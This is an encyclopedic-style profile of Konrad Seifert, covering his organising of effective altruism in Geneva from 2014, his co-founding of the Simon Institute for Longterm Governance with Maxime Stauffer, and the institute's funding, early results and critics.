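# Konrad Seifert: from effective altruism organising in Geneva to co-leading the Simon Institute

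## Organising effective altruism in Geneva, 2014 to 2020

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in 2021. The Geneva think tank works with the United Nations and other international bodies on risks to humanity as a whole, and since 2023 mainly on artificial intelligence. It still listed them as co-directors in March 2026. They had previously co-founded Effective Altruism Geneva (EA Geneva) in 2015, one of the earliest groups of its kind in Switzerland. Over the next several years, Seifert turned it from a student circle into an association with paid staff.

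### The ideas and the city

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. One student association listed in the University of Geneva's *Associations d'étudiant.e.x.s* says it aims to help others as much as possible through careers, activities and donations. Members compare problems by how much good an extra hour or franc would do, and may change jobs or give away part of their income as a result.

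Many of them are also longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. They usually argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small change in those people's prospects would matter a great deal. They therefore pay attention to global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Existential risks are the narrower set of risks that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one.

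Geneva owes its place in diplomacy largely to Swiss neutrality. The League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, settled there in 1920, and the UN took over its buildings in 1946. International agencies for health, labour, refugees and human rights have their headquarters in the city, and states keep permanent missions there to deal with them. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) estimated that policy events bring more people to Geneva each year than the 300,000 who live there. The city is a promising place to recruit people to work on global risks, though many of the people organisers reach will soon move away. EA Geneva's organisers considered how long a person was likely to stay when deciding what to offer.

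### From a meetup to a staffed association

Seifert began a degree in international relations in 2014 and met Stauffer through it. He posts as konrad on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where his earliest listed post is about a Geneva meetup in April 2015. The association followed on 13 October 2015, according to *EA Switzerland* (Pham and Steimke, 2024), a strategy paper by the team that now runs the national organisation.

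In 2016 Seifert left university without a degree. He and Stauffer explained this as a decision to professionalise and expand EA Geneva's projects. According to his profile on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, he had also grown disillusioned with the course and wanted to work on projects of his own. EA Geneva remained a small community run alongside its founders' studies until July 2017, when it began to employ full-time staff.

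Money for such posts came to depend on community building grants. Community building is the movement's term for recruiting, advising and organising people around effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports local groups and runs the movement's conferences, pays some people to do it. One of these grants later paid Seifert, until he gave it up to work on the Simon Institute. According to Seifert, in 2018 CEA judged recipients by one measure, the number of people they had steered towards "priority roles", although grantees could also report other achievements. EA Geneva accepted these terms because its team thought they made sense.

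A larger funder backed CEA and had its own view of which roles had priority. Pham and Steimke estimated in 2024 that 80 to 90 per cent of the money for these grants, and for a related infrastructure fund, came from the foundation Open Philanthropy's team working on global catastrophic risks. They asked how far a national group should let this shape its own priorities. The programme has since shrunk. According to *Regional EA groups should incubate more hot takes on EA* (2026), CEA's programme became "grant only" in early 2026 and another body, EA Funds, took over evaluating applications.

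### The funnel

*Local Community Building Funnel and Activities* (August 2018), which Seifert wrote with his colleague Nora Ammann, is the fullest account of the daily work of EA Geneva's staff. In marketing, a funnel is a series of steps with fewer people remaining at each one. Theirs had two goals: to get local people into the roles where they could do most good, and to keep the local community healthy. Seifert and Ammann conceded that the first goal often felt like it got in the way of the second, especially when a group was new.

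Newcomers usually first came to a public themed social, an evening with drinks in a quiet place that drew 15 to 30 people. It began with a ten-minute introduction to effective altruism, followed by a talk, discussion or exercise that a member led for an hour or two, and then at least an hour of conversation. The staff also gave talks to outside audiences such as the local Rotary club. They considered one or two new active members a good result, and attempts to start collaborations through these talks had mostly failed.

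The introduction workshop came next and was the first stage that selected participants. People who signed up promised to do thirty minutes of reading beforehand, partly to prevent misconceptions about the movement (such as the belief that it means "helping where you can see the impact with your own eyes") and partly to show who was willing to make the effort. The six-hour curriculum covered the principles, the comparison of causes, ethics, human reasoning, the worldwide movement, and careers and donations. EA Geneva tried it as three weekly sessions and as a single eight-hour day with lunch, and slightly preferred the single day because of its effect on the group. Each workshop had 10 to 16 participants.

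People who finished the first workshop became "members". Those who already knew the material could skip it if two established members had each met them alone and agreed. Members could join working groups, use the internal chat and the coworking space, and find a mentor. They could also propose working groups, but only the "core" could lead them. Core members had completed a second, advanced workshop on ethical decision-making and coordination, and could also train as facilitators and attend the discussion dinners. To be invited to the advanced workshop, a person needed to have had good conversations with at least two core members. A working group on policymaking later grew into the Simon Institute.

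The group used one-to-one meetings throughout its programme. They lasted thirty minutes to an hour and had a stated purpose, such as discussing a career plan, and staff kept notes in a tracking system for later analysis. Each full-time employee usually held one to three a week, and up to twice that in some weeks of spring and autumn. Seifert and Ammann thought these meetings were among the most effective tools a group has from its first day. In hindsight, they thought their early attempts to widen the range of activities had mostly been a waste of time, and that they would have learned faster by running only the core steps.

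In the comments, Seifert gave figures for EA Geneva to an organiser from Madison, whose own group had six to ten regulars. EA Geneva had 83 members and was adding about 20 a quarter. He expected 20 to 50 per cent to become regulars and 10 to 30 per cent to do more than attend occasionally. The core had 15 people, and he forecast that it would grow two- to fourfold by the end of 2018. The advanced workshop was supposed to define the core, but the first one was still a week away, so the 15 were people whom the staff already knew to be active and well informed. He had no data on how many members stayed longer than a year, which a new annual membership renewal was meant to provide.

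In 2019 another reader asked how accurate the growth assumptions had been, but Seifert didn't see the question until February 2021. By then the core had more than 30 members, and he said the number of new members it needed was within his growth projections. However, 30 was the bottom of the range he had projected for the end of 2018, more than two years earlier. Between 10 and 20 core members, a third or more of the group, were leaving each year, so EA Geneva had to recruit 20 to 30 a year to keep growing. It had also replaced both workshops with a standard introductory seminar series and a fellowship tailored to each participant. Seifert expected growth to level off within two years and staff to focus on getting existing members more involved.

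All these numbers measure attendance and commitment. The funnel's first goal was to move people into important work, but neither the post nor Seifert's replies include a count of people who took such a job because of EA Geneva, or any comparison with what they would have done otherwise. The best outside support comes from an organiser of the Czech group, who commented that his group had converged on much the same three layers, although it favoured weekend retreats over one-day workshops. This suggests that other organisers find the design sensible, but it provides little evidence about its effects.

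### A network of communities

A month after the funnel post, Seifert published *Better models for EA development* (September 2018), writing as "we" for EA Geneva. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had that year spoken of everyone who identifies with effective altruism as a community. Seifert wanted to keep the term for "a group of humans with a shared identity who care for each other". Nobody has the time or mental capacity to look after thousands of people, he argued, so a global community in this sense cannot exist. A network of communities can, each with about thirty people, roughly the size of a hunter-gatherer band. Members of the network owe one another moral concern, but they take care of each other only within their own community.

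"Community building" had come to cover marketing, recruitment, training and coordination, and Seifert thought that specialised professionals would do most of this better than volunteers scattered across dozens of cities. He argued that CEA should become a "network developer", responsible for quality and alignment across the network, while local communities looked after their members and formed teams around concrete projects. He cited the grant that EA Geneva had accepted as an example, writing that its metric was a reasonable measure of recruitment but "just does not have much to do with community".

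Seifert's point that anyone can care for only a limited number of people is hard to dispute, but he supported other claims less well. He suggested that the underlying cause of reports that people felt unsafe in the movement was a missing sense of belonging, not discrimination or a lack of diversity. He offered no evidence for this, and more than one of these explanations could be true. He also had no data for his claim that organisations without a paid community at their core achieve less, though he pointed to Berkeley and Oxford, where the movement's hubs seemed to have grown from small circles of friends and colleagues.

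A reader who liked the distinctions objected that the recommendations were half hidden. The reader asked whether Seifert wanted more money for community building, in which case the evidence was missing, or was only suggesting a hypothesis, and how his proposal differed from the status quo. Seifert answered that people with time to spare should start with direct work, such as coaching promising individuals on their careers, before founding a local group and organising meetups. Those who completed a training could get a first grant, with renewal tied to a few standard metrics. The difference from the status quo, he wrote, was "Mostly the labels and definitions". This satisfied the reader, and Seifert added a note to the top of the post telling people to read the exchange first. His clarified proposal claims less than the post seemed to. The advice to start with direct work also fits poorly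 with the history of EA Geneva, which had begun with a meetup, though Seifert had already expressed some regret about those early years in the funnel post.

Discussion of the question continued after the post. The EA Forum's *Network building* page lists the post next to David Nash's "Community vs Network" of December 2019. In *EA is a global community*, Davidmanheim (2022) asked whether effective altruism should be one, shortly after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the movement.

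In 2021 Seifert returned to the subject of small groups in *The role of tribes in achieving lasting impact and how to create them*, which he and Ammann adapted from a talk they had given that February to the effective altruism group at University College London. They used "tribe" to mean a support community small enough for all its members to know each other, in which people share resources almost unconditionally, without tracking who owes what. Members of a club or a firm also have shared interests, but they trade on stated terms.

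They described five stages: finding people, learning to communicate, working together, making the group explicit through meetings and shared goals, and adapting when things go wrong. Their reasoning relies on the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Each hunter can catch a rabbit alone or join the others to catch a stag, which is worth far more but escapes if anyone stays away. A hunter who goes for the rabbit may doubt that the others will turn up, so what looks like betrayal is often a failure of trust or communication. The sensible response is usually to talk and cooperate again. A group that builds trust on small projects can then risk larger ones.

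The authors' evidence was their own experience in community building and among their friends. They acknowledged that tribes do not seem to have driven much historical progress and that they had no good sense of how large a tribe could grow. In July 2022 Nora Ammann added a note that she no longer fully endorsed the post's framing and contents, though she still found many of the ideas useful. The other five people behind the post, including Seifert, stood by it and considered their investment worthwhile "even from a pure impact maximisation point of view". Ammann did not specify which parts she now thought wrong, and a reader asked her to.

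### EA Geneva and EA Switzerland

Later profiles differ on which organisation Seifert co-founded. The European Leadership Network's *Konrad Seifert* credits him with co-founding Effective Altruism Switzerland and turning it into a professional body with an annual budget of about half a million Swiss francs, while Stauffer's Manifund profile has him co-founding Effective Altruism Geneva. Pham and Steimke explained that EA Switzerland resulted from a merger between EA Geneva and EA Zurich, which started in 2016, and that EA Geneva is its legal host. Seifert therefore co-founded the older of the two groups that merged. In June 2026, OnlineInfo.ch's *Association Effective Altruism Geneva* (2026), an extract of public register data, still listed the association as active under its Geneva name.

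The Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information* mentions an association in Basel that was also called Effective Altruism Switzerland, but it is a different body from the one in Seifert's profile. The Basel association was a predecessor of the foundation and dissolved on 15 December 2015, two months after EA Geneva began. EA Geneva shared some early history with the foundation before becoming a separate project.

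The budget figure is undated, so it doesn't show how large EA Geneva was before the merger or how much of the growth took place under Seifert. EA Switzerland's *Effective Altruism Switzerland* page lists around 200 active members, two full-time organisers and local groups in five cities. The Geneva group is now one of these, with a chat group and occasional events.

Seifert's profiles at the European Leadership Network and Manifund both list him as a board member of EA Switzerland, and the first also lists him as a volunteer adviser on careers and donations. Neither profile is dated, and the register extract of June 2026 names no board members, so it is unconfirmed whether he is still on the board.

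## Founding the Simon Institute with Maxime Stauffer

While Seifert was building up EA Geneva's membership, he and Stauffer also led its policy working group. By the time they announced the Simon Institute on 29 March 2021, the group had spent about three years on research and networking under the heading "understanding and improving policymaking". Stauffer and Seifert wrote that more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers had led to the institute's design, and that most of the policy people they spoke to saw a need for support. This is the founders' own summary, and an official can easily agree in an interview that help would be welcome. Stauffer and Seifert set up a separate organisation because they wanted to grow beyond their personal networks.

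### From a book to working papers

The group had first planned a book, *Longterm Political Decision-making*, for policy practitioners and scholars of the policy process. In July 2020 Stauffer, who posts as maxime, and Seifert asked the EA Forum for comments on it in *Call for feedback and input on longterm policy book proposal*. The book would have made the case for longtermist policy, explained how policymaking works and how outsiders influence it, and ended with a research agenda. It would also have reviewed four ways of improving political decisions: multi-criteria analysis (scoring options against several goals at once), serious games, nudging and diversity. The chapter on influence recommended an insider strategy, so the founders held this view before they had an institute.

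Policy practitioners who commented were lukewarm about the book. One of them, weeatquince, who promoted long-term policymaking in the UK parliament, expected it to be of "medium-low value" to policymakers. The commenter thought the chapters on the policy process looked accurate but basic, and that comparing the four methods seemed an academic exercise, since officials would rarely have to choose between them. Khorton, who also worked in policy, would have been disappointed to buy a book on longtermist policymaking and find it "just explaining how my job works". Another reader thought the general chapters and the longtermist ones belonged in different publications. In a second comment, weeatquince encouraged the founders to develop the idea, because a good summary of academic research on policy change could be very useful. Neither founder replied in the thread.

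By the time of the announcement they had put the book aside in favour of working papers, which they said would make their past work more useful and let them revise it faster. They didn't mention the criticism, though separate papers solve the problem of chapters that don't belong together. The five foundational papers they listed cover much the same topics as the book: policymaking for the long term, how policy changes, advocacy, decision-making and a research agenda.

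The first, *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, introduced "long-term institutional fit", which has spatial, temporal, functional and representational dimensions. A national health ministry, for example, is a poor spatial fit for a pandemic, because the disease spreads beyond the borders where the ministry's authority ends. A parliament elected every four years may be a poor temporal fit for a slow-moving risk. According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's *Update on the Simon Institute* (April 2022), the journal *Futures* rejected this paper, and *Government Information Quarterly* rejected a review of four strategies for better decisions. *Complexity* accepted a more technical paper on computer models of the policy process after major revisions.

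### The founders and their board

The institute is named after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American scholar who won the Turing Award in computing in 1975 and the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. He is best known for his theory of bounded rationality, in which people make decisions with limited time, information and mental capacity, and so often settle for an option that is good enough. The founders said his research represented much of the knowledge they were building on. It also fits their view that officials in international policymaking had more information than they could use.

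Stauffer brought most of the research background. According to his Manifund profile, he studied international relations at the University of Geneva and computational mathematics at Johns Hopkins University. He had done forecasting research at Geneva's Graduate Institute, advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on using evidence in policy, and co-founded the Social Complexity Lab, which applies the study of complex systems to policy questions. When the institute began, he was working at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. According to the University of Geneva's *Geneva Science-Policy Interface* page, the university launched it in October 2018, with support from the Swiss foreign ministry, to help researchers work with the city's international organisations. The founders said Stauffer's work there had taught them that intermediaries can help academics inform policy debates,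 and they designed the Simon Institute as one.

From the start, Seifert was the contact for donations and fundraising, and Stauffer for research and policy collaborations. A year later Seifert was also the contact for general inquiries. At that time he was the only person working full-time for the institute, while Stauffer gave it at most 60 per cent of a working week and was paid by the university. According to his profile, Stauffer also developed the strategy with Seifert, so the division was not strict.

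The founders gave themselves no titles in the announcement. The European Leadership Network lists Seifert as co-CEO, and Manifund does the same for Stauffer. The World Economic Forum's *Maxime Stauffer* page gives his title as "Co-Founder and Chief Executive Officer", which may just be a shortened form, as nothing else suggests that he ran the institute alone. None of these profiles gives the date they became co-CEOs or explains how they settle disagreements. In 2021 they described themselves as a highly complementary pair who had worked together for almost six years.

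The governing board had six members, most of them specialists in decisions or in risk:

- Ralph Hertwig directed the Centre for Adaptive Rationality at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin, which studies how people decide under uncertainty and so works in Simon's tradition.
- Konstantinos Katsikopoulos was head of research in the University of Southampton's department of decision analytics and risk.
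- Igor Linkov, a senior science and technology manager at the US Army Corps of Engineers, had experience of risk work inside a government.
- Catherine Rhodes was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.
- Martina Kunz was a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the consequences of AI.
- Nicolas Seidler directed the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. He had earlier spent over ten years building contacts with international organisations for the Internet Society, a non-profit that works for open internet access, according to the World Science Forum's *Mr Nicolas Seidler*.

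None of the six was listed as a serving diplomat or UN official, although the founders had advisers on diplomacy. The board had full power to decide whether the institute should continue after its two-year trial. Seifert quoted Hertwig as saying that the task was to find out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases", and added that the founders themselves were unsure. Seidler was an awkward choice for this role because he headed the organisation where Stauffer worked, which was also a partner in the institute's training.

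### From a training session to a safer world

The founders' theory of change, their account of how their activities would lead to the results they wanted, starts with the flourishing of civilisation and works down to training. It is easier to follow from the bottom up.

The institute would train diplomats, civil servants and others who shape international policy. According to EA Funds' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* page, most think tanks supply information, whereas the institute would help people process what they already had. One of the first projects was a tabletop exercise on pandemic preparedness, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. It was intended for officials and experts involved with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

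The next step was better decisions. The founders wanted policymakers to pay more attention to ethics and scientific evidence, to understand complex systems and "tail risks" (unlikely but extreme events), to act sensibly when time is short and facts are uncertain, and to deal better with disagreement and groupthink.

Policymakers with these abilities could then put neglected dangers on the agenda, for example by having the UN's post-2030 goals cover catastrophic risks other than climate change. They could also reform institutions to take the interests of future generations into account, and help change how societies think about progress and the people who will live later. As a result, governments and international organisations would anticipate and reduce global catastrophic risks and build systems that withstand shocks, giving civilisation a better chance to survive and flourish. The founders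 made policy central because they considered it the most influential form of deliberate coordination around values.

The step from better decisions to a longtermist agenda is the most doubtful. A diplomat who has learned to reason well about uncertainty can use the skill just as easily for a government's short-term interests. The founders' plan included training in ethics and a Geneva network of civil servants and researchers who already cared about the long term and would be allies for the newly trained people. They also intended to test their tools in real policy settings. In spring 2021 they had no results yet, and Seifert told a commenter that they still needed to establish baselines for measuring results.

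### Why Geneva, and why that name

Preventing a global catastrophe is a public good. Every country benefits regardless of who pays, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Future generations also benefit but can't pay or vote. The founders therefore saw the problem as both neglected and international. Nuclear war arises from how countries deal with one another, and pandemics need a coordinated response. The founders also saw a gap in the effective altruism movement, whose policy organisations worked mainly on national policy in the United States and Britain. National security concerns there seemed to limit what these organisations could do.

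Geneva's diplomatic missions also gave the founders a route to national governments. The founders already had contacts in the city and would have had to build new ones elsewhere. Local foundations held 17 billion dollars, by the founders' figure, and were almost impossible to approach from outside. The founders also considered Brussels, and expected to support a similar effort there if the institute proved useful.

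They put "longterm governance" in the name to help establish it as a field. They argued that the name would be unusual without putting people off, because concern for future generations was already respectable in policy circles, as the UN's sustainability agenda and the EU's foresight work showed. They also thought it would make allies easier to find and remind them of their values if an attractive but irrelevant project came along.

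They avoided effective altruism branding, however, because they saw risks of reputational damage, politicisation and conflict with the movement's other activities. The separation was mostly in presentation. They announced the institute on the EA Forum, shared its career advice with EA Geneva and at first took donations through that association. They told forum readers that they had written the institute's website for policymakers and the post for the movement. An official who looked up "longtermism" would still soon have found effective altruism.

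The founders also ruled out public campaigns and policy recommendations for the foreseeable future. If an opportunity arose, they would work closely with other longtermist organisations. A year later, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance still made no recommendations of its own and developed policy ideas only with subject experts. This was partly because, it said, longtermists agreed that well-tested proposals were lacking, especially at international level. The institute has since changed this policy. Its fundraising profile on Every.org, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, lists developing policy recommendations among its activities, now with a focus on AI.

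### Insiders and campaigners

The longest discussion under the announcement was about this caution. MichaelA, who had already commented on a draft, broadly agreed with it but wanted to test the reasoning. The founders seemed to offer a choice between campaigning in public and building an organisation first. MichaelA pointed out that a group could also research which policies to recommend, or put specific proposals quietly to a few policymakers, which might work especially well for cheap, technical measures that most people ignore.

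Seifert replied that building capacity included quiet, targeted advocacy, which helps identify allies and allows small, low-risk trials. For now, the institute would argue only in general terms that policymakers undervalue the long-term future and neglect catastrophic threats. Its specific advice would be about how to make decisions, where it had more knowledge to draw on and fewer conflicts of interest. The rule against recommendations was therefore narrower than it had seemed in the announcement.

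MichaelA then asked for evidence, ideally a comparison of past groups that had started with public campaigns, private advocacy or building an organisation. Seifert cited findings from two forthcoming working papers. He wrote that research, especially in the United States, had established that an advocacy campaign's budget does not correlate with its success, whereas an advocate's number of connections and knowledge of institutions correlate with performance. A systematic review of how academics engage with policy supported these findings. He conceded that the relative effectiveness of insiders and outsiders could deserve more scrutiny. Because the question was not the institute's top priority, he offered to share the material with anyone who had time to pursue it.

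This evidence is useful, but it bears on a slightly different question, because insiders have budgets too and public campaigners can be well connected. Two rich opponents may also cancel each other out, which would hide any effect of money. Findings about lobbying in Washington may not apply to UN bodies in Geneva. MichaelA, who had not checked the links, called the evidence a small update in favour of insider work.

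The sharpest disagreement was over where political opportunities come from. Seifert had said that trusted insiders can create them rather than wait for them. MichaelA suggested that campaigners can too, since public advocacy had probably made climate change a voting issue, and marches and protests seemed to have opened the way for civil rights legislation. Seifert answered that public advocacy "doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". He argued that policymakers under pressure want to be seen to act and often do whatever looks best at the time, so pressure helps only when a worked-out proposal is ready to push through. A campaign is also hard to redirect once its organisers learn something new. He made an exception for people with only one chance to influence an agenda, who might as well try public advocacy and hope for the best.

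His warning about half-ready proposals is sound, and it suited a field that by his own account had few finished designs. But he did not discuss either of MichaelA's examples, climate change and civil rights. If protest made governments take up either issue in the first place, it did more than speed up measures that insiders had already prepared.

Another difficulty was that a catastrophe might come, or an important policy be settled, before a patient organisation was ready. Seifert sympathised but thought a new organisation could not act urgently in any lasting way, because established ones first wait to see whether it survives. He also thought alarmism would quickly use up what credibility the institute had. He expected most of its impact "5-20 years down the line" (2026 to 2041), with the review of the UN's 2030 goals as a possible milestone, but thought it should be able to take meaningful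 action directly within five years. MichaelA proposed that longtermists as a whole should spread their efforts over near-term and later opportunities, with the institute working on the later ones, and Seifert agreed.

Seifert did not answer two of MichaelA's points. He never said whether anyone had made the historical comparison. He had argued that there were no voters to mobilise because the institute dealt mostly with international civil servants. MichaelA replied that voters elect the European Parliament, and that the founders had listed their EU connections among the institute's assets. MichaelA added that UN delegates take instructions from governments that voters can influence, and that public opinion seemed to have affected some countries' positions on nuclear weapons treaties. Seifert did not respond, although his own theory of change included a shift in how whole societies think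 about future generations, which would be hard to bring about through officials alone.

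## Early results, funding and critics of the institute

### The two-year test

When they launched the institute in March 2021, Stauffer and Seifert gave themselves 24 months to expand it and produce "first signs of impact". The board would then decide, in mid-March 2023, whether they had succeeded. After at most a year and a half of work, they expected surveys and case studies to show that:

- policymakers were using ideas and tools from the institute's training;
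- policymakers understood global catastrophic risks and longtermism better;
- longtermists understood international policymaking better;
- individuals had improved their career plans;
- the institute's research could pass academic peer review.

Aaron Gertler, who commented on the announcement, admired the commitment to ask whether the organisation should exist, but found some of the metrics "a bit fuzzy". He also asked what would happen if the board decided that the founders had failed. Seifert agreed about the metrics and planned to set baselines with the first pilots by the end of September 2021, then collect data for a year. He said the response to a negative verdict would depend on the details of the board's conclusion. None of the criteria had a threshold, so one official using one tool, or one accepted paper, could have counted as a pass.

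There is no known public record of the board's decision. The institute carried on after March 2023, so the board evidently didn't close it, but it is unclear what evidence the members saw or whether they held a formal review. The fullest public evidence on the five criteria is the founders' own review of April 2022, about halfway through the trial, in which they promised a more systematic assessment in the third quarter of that year.

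### The first year

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance reported that in its first twelve months it received about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000), ran 18 events for 504 attendees and produced 14 texts. It also reported building a database of 270 key contacts and admitting 66 people to a network on long-term governance.

These totals measure activity, much of it outside the diplomatic world. Ten of the events were talks, mostly at universities and research centres or for effective altruism groups. One event closer to the institute's purpose dealt with information overload in decision-making and had speakers from the European Commission and the World Health Organization. The 80 people who attended rated it good or excellent.

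The pandemic badly disrupted the institute's original plan. UN meetings in March and July 2021 moved online, and the institute's long in-person formats didn't fit the shortened slots. A two-hour workshop on behavioural science and existential risk, meant for the UN's High-Level Political Forum on sustainable development, became a talk about using evidence in decisions. The tabletop exercise on pandemics was also hard to run, because it took three hours, which diplomats could hardly spare, and many of them would have needed security clearance to take part. The founders concluded that they should take the exercise into missions and training programmes that officials already used. By then the UN Library and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy had invited them to run it.

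The review therefore contains little evidence for the first criterion, that officials were using what they had learned in training. For the second, the best case is a two-day online workshop with the Cambridge centre CSER, which brought together about 30 people, half of them researchers and half policy specialists from international organisations. Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER, who had asked for the institute's help, reported that its ideas and facilitation had been instrumental. She was well placed to judge, but CSER's executive director sat on the institute's board. After the workshop, the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council expressed an interest in understanding catastrophic risks better, though this committed them to very little.

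The Simon Institute showed more signs of progress with longtermists, who were easier to reach. More than 15 researchers attended a presentation at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves said she would help clarify concepts of existential risk for use in policy. The founders also held about 33 career advice calls. One young leader decided to stay at a French think tank, and a scholar chose a master's degree in public policy over going into politics. Nobody can yet say whether these were better choices, and the founders expected most of the value to appear only after several years.

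Peer review was the only criterion that outsiders applied. The institute met it with one of three papers, on computer models. This paper was the furthest from the institute's practical work, since the founders said it was not meant to be directly useful to policymakers.

### What a dinner was worth

The review's most concrete estimate is for a dinner in November 2021, when the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva. The biosecurity group of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, had asked the Simon Institute for help with its visit. The Simon Institute gave practical advice and arranged lunches and dinners, including this one with senior people from key national delegations and international organisations. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A longtermist grantmaker in biosecurity said afterwards that they would have paid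 about $50,000 for it.

Taken at face value, the estimate means the dinner was worth seven or eight times what it cost. It is some evidence that a specialist who allocates money highly valued this kind of access, which visiting researchers would struggle to arrange. But it comes from one unnamed person who shared the founders' outlook and didn't have to pay. The institute also picked the dinner as a highlight of its year, so its other events were probably worth less.

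A price for the evening does not measure its effect on biological risk. To affect that risk, the evening would have had to change something, such as a delegation's position or the direction of a research project. The institute reported that the contacts had already been useful to other longtermist projects, but did not name any. It described its impact estimates in general as "educated guesses".

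### Why funders hesitated

At the launch, the founders said they could use between $113,000 and about $2 million in 2021. They applied mainly to EA Funds, which granted $46,000 of the roughly $600,000 they requested across six proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, rejected an application without comment. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, found the institute promising but thought its track record was too short to recommend it.

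According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, funders worried mainly that a new organisation with ambitious, public plans might do harm. The institute had little record of policy work that took such risks into account. Funders also found an organisation harder to assess than two individuals and thought it would be harder to shut down if it failed. The founders felt they had to apply as an organisation because officials would not otherwise take them seriously. The EA Infrastructure Fund, part of EA Funds, decided to fund a minimal version of the institute and reassess it after March 2022. In talks with longtermist funders, the founders also agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until then.

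The possible harm was mostly to ideas and relationships. A badly framed event could confuse officials about existential risk, put off allies or direct their efforts to something unimportant, and a clumsy organisation could discourage better ones from entering the field. The founders thought they were unlikely to be causing such harm. They wrote that people with experience of international policy had told them the work was not particularly risky, while those who knew the UN less well were more worried. This is somewhat reassuring, though people who work in a system may also be slow to see what an outsider could damage there. The founders added that a lack of money was itself a risk, since two people could not manage a public crisis.

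The Swiss government's international law division also agreed to pay CHF 50,000 for a project on existential risk governance, and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface agreed to pay CHF 30,000 for the tabletop exercise. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. Together with the money from EA Funds, this comes to about CHF 190,000. The institute received CHF 144,000, presumably because some of the agreed money had yet to arrive. Both institutional grants had links to the board, since Linkov led the risk governance project and Seidler ran the Interface.

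In April 2022 Seifert was the only full-time worker, and his salary was guaranteed only until June. Stauffer was working about 140 per cent of a normal week across two jobs, and a single contractor had started in March. The founders published three budgets. About CHF 600,000 would let both of them work full-time for two years, about CHF 4 million would pay for a team until 2025, and CHF 8 million would add specialists in biosecurity and AI governance. A commenter suggested that an individual grantmaker could promise the smallest sum as a backstop, so that Stauffer could leave his university job without waiting for the larger funders. Seifert replied that they were in touch with one such person, but that the amount was not trivial.

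### Our Common Agenda

The CHF 4 million budget was for work on *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres that proposed reforms to international cooperation. The report introduced existential risk and "intergenerational global public goods" (things that benefit everyone, including people not yet born) into UN discussions. By the institute's count, 17 of its 69 proposals were directly relevant to longtermist goals. The founders called 2021 a breakthrough in policymakers' responsiveness to these concerns. Longtermists, including the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from CSER and the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies), had helped bring this about by using personal contacts in Guterres's office to introduce the two concepts.

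In their first year, the founders found that many officials understood risk less well than expected and asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so much that was already happening seemed dangerous. A report from the Secretary-General might help, because it gave everyone a common reference that officials could cite without having to defend longtermism. The founders expected the process to affect national priorities through agreements between governments, and perhaps through new or updated treaties. They also hoped to find new allies and influence the update of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

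The institute said the Secretary-General's office had asked it to contribute. It planned to write a briefing for the UN's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, supply research for a first global risk report and build an alliance of supportive states. It also planned to interview people across the UN, track statements and events with automated tools, and hold a retreat for longtermist policy organisations in January 2023. This work was to lead up to the Summit of the Future, then planned for September 2023. After the summit, the founders would publish an evaluation and reconsider their plans.

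The opportunity suited the institute, whose main assets were its location and contacts. It also tied the institute to a timetable and a text that governments controlled. If governments dropped the passages on existential risk, much of the work would have produced little except new contacts.

### Sempere's criticism

Before commenting on the review, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher in the effective altruism movement, asked whether the founders wanted something "overly negative and perhaps inaccurate". He proposed Crocker's rules, under which the recipient invites bluntness and promises not to take offence, and the founders accepted.

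He mainly doubted the UN itself, which he considered mediocre and not very relevant. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, came about outside the UN, and the Biological Weapons Convention had a tiny budget. The United States was often reluctant to work through UN bodies. He also questioned the institute's premise that no single country could secure humanity against any of the key risks. He suggested that the world might be in a decent position if the United States, China and perhaps Britain simply avoided an AI arms race.

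These are fair reasons for doubt, but they don't settle the matter. A treaty between two nuclear powers is a poor guide to pandemics, which can start anywhere. The convention's small budget may mean that governments don't care about it, or that a little outside help would make a big difference. His AI example is his strongest because few countries lead in AI, although even that restraint would need some form of international agreement.

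Most of the institute's results came from collaborations, and Sempere was unsure of its "Shapley and counterfactual value". Its counterfactual value is what would have been lost without it. Its Shapley value is its share of the credit, calculated by averaging what it adds over every order in which the partners could have joined.

Suppose the dinner was worth $50,000 and needed both the Oxford group and the Simon Institute. Each partner's counterfactual value is then the full $50,000, and the two add up to twice what the dinner was worth. The Shapley value gives each of them $25,000. If the Oxford group could have arranged a dinner worth $40,000 alone, while the institute alone could have arranged nothing of value, the institute's counterfactual value falls to $10,000 and its Shapley value to $5,000, which is less than the dinner cost. According to the review, the Oxford group would have been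 "unlikely" to meet these people otherwise, and Sempere wanted to know how unlikely.

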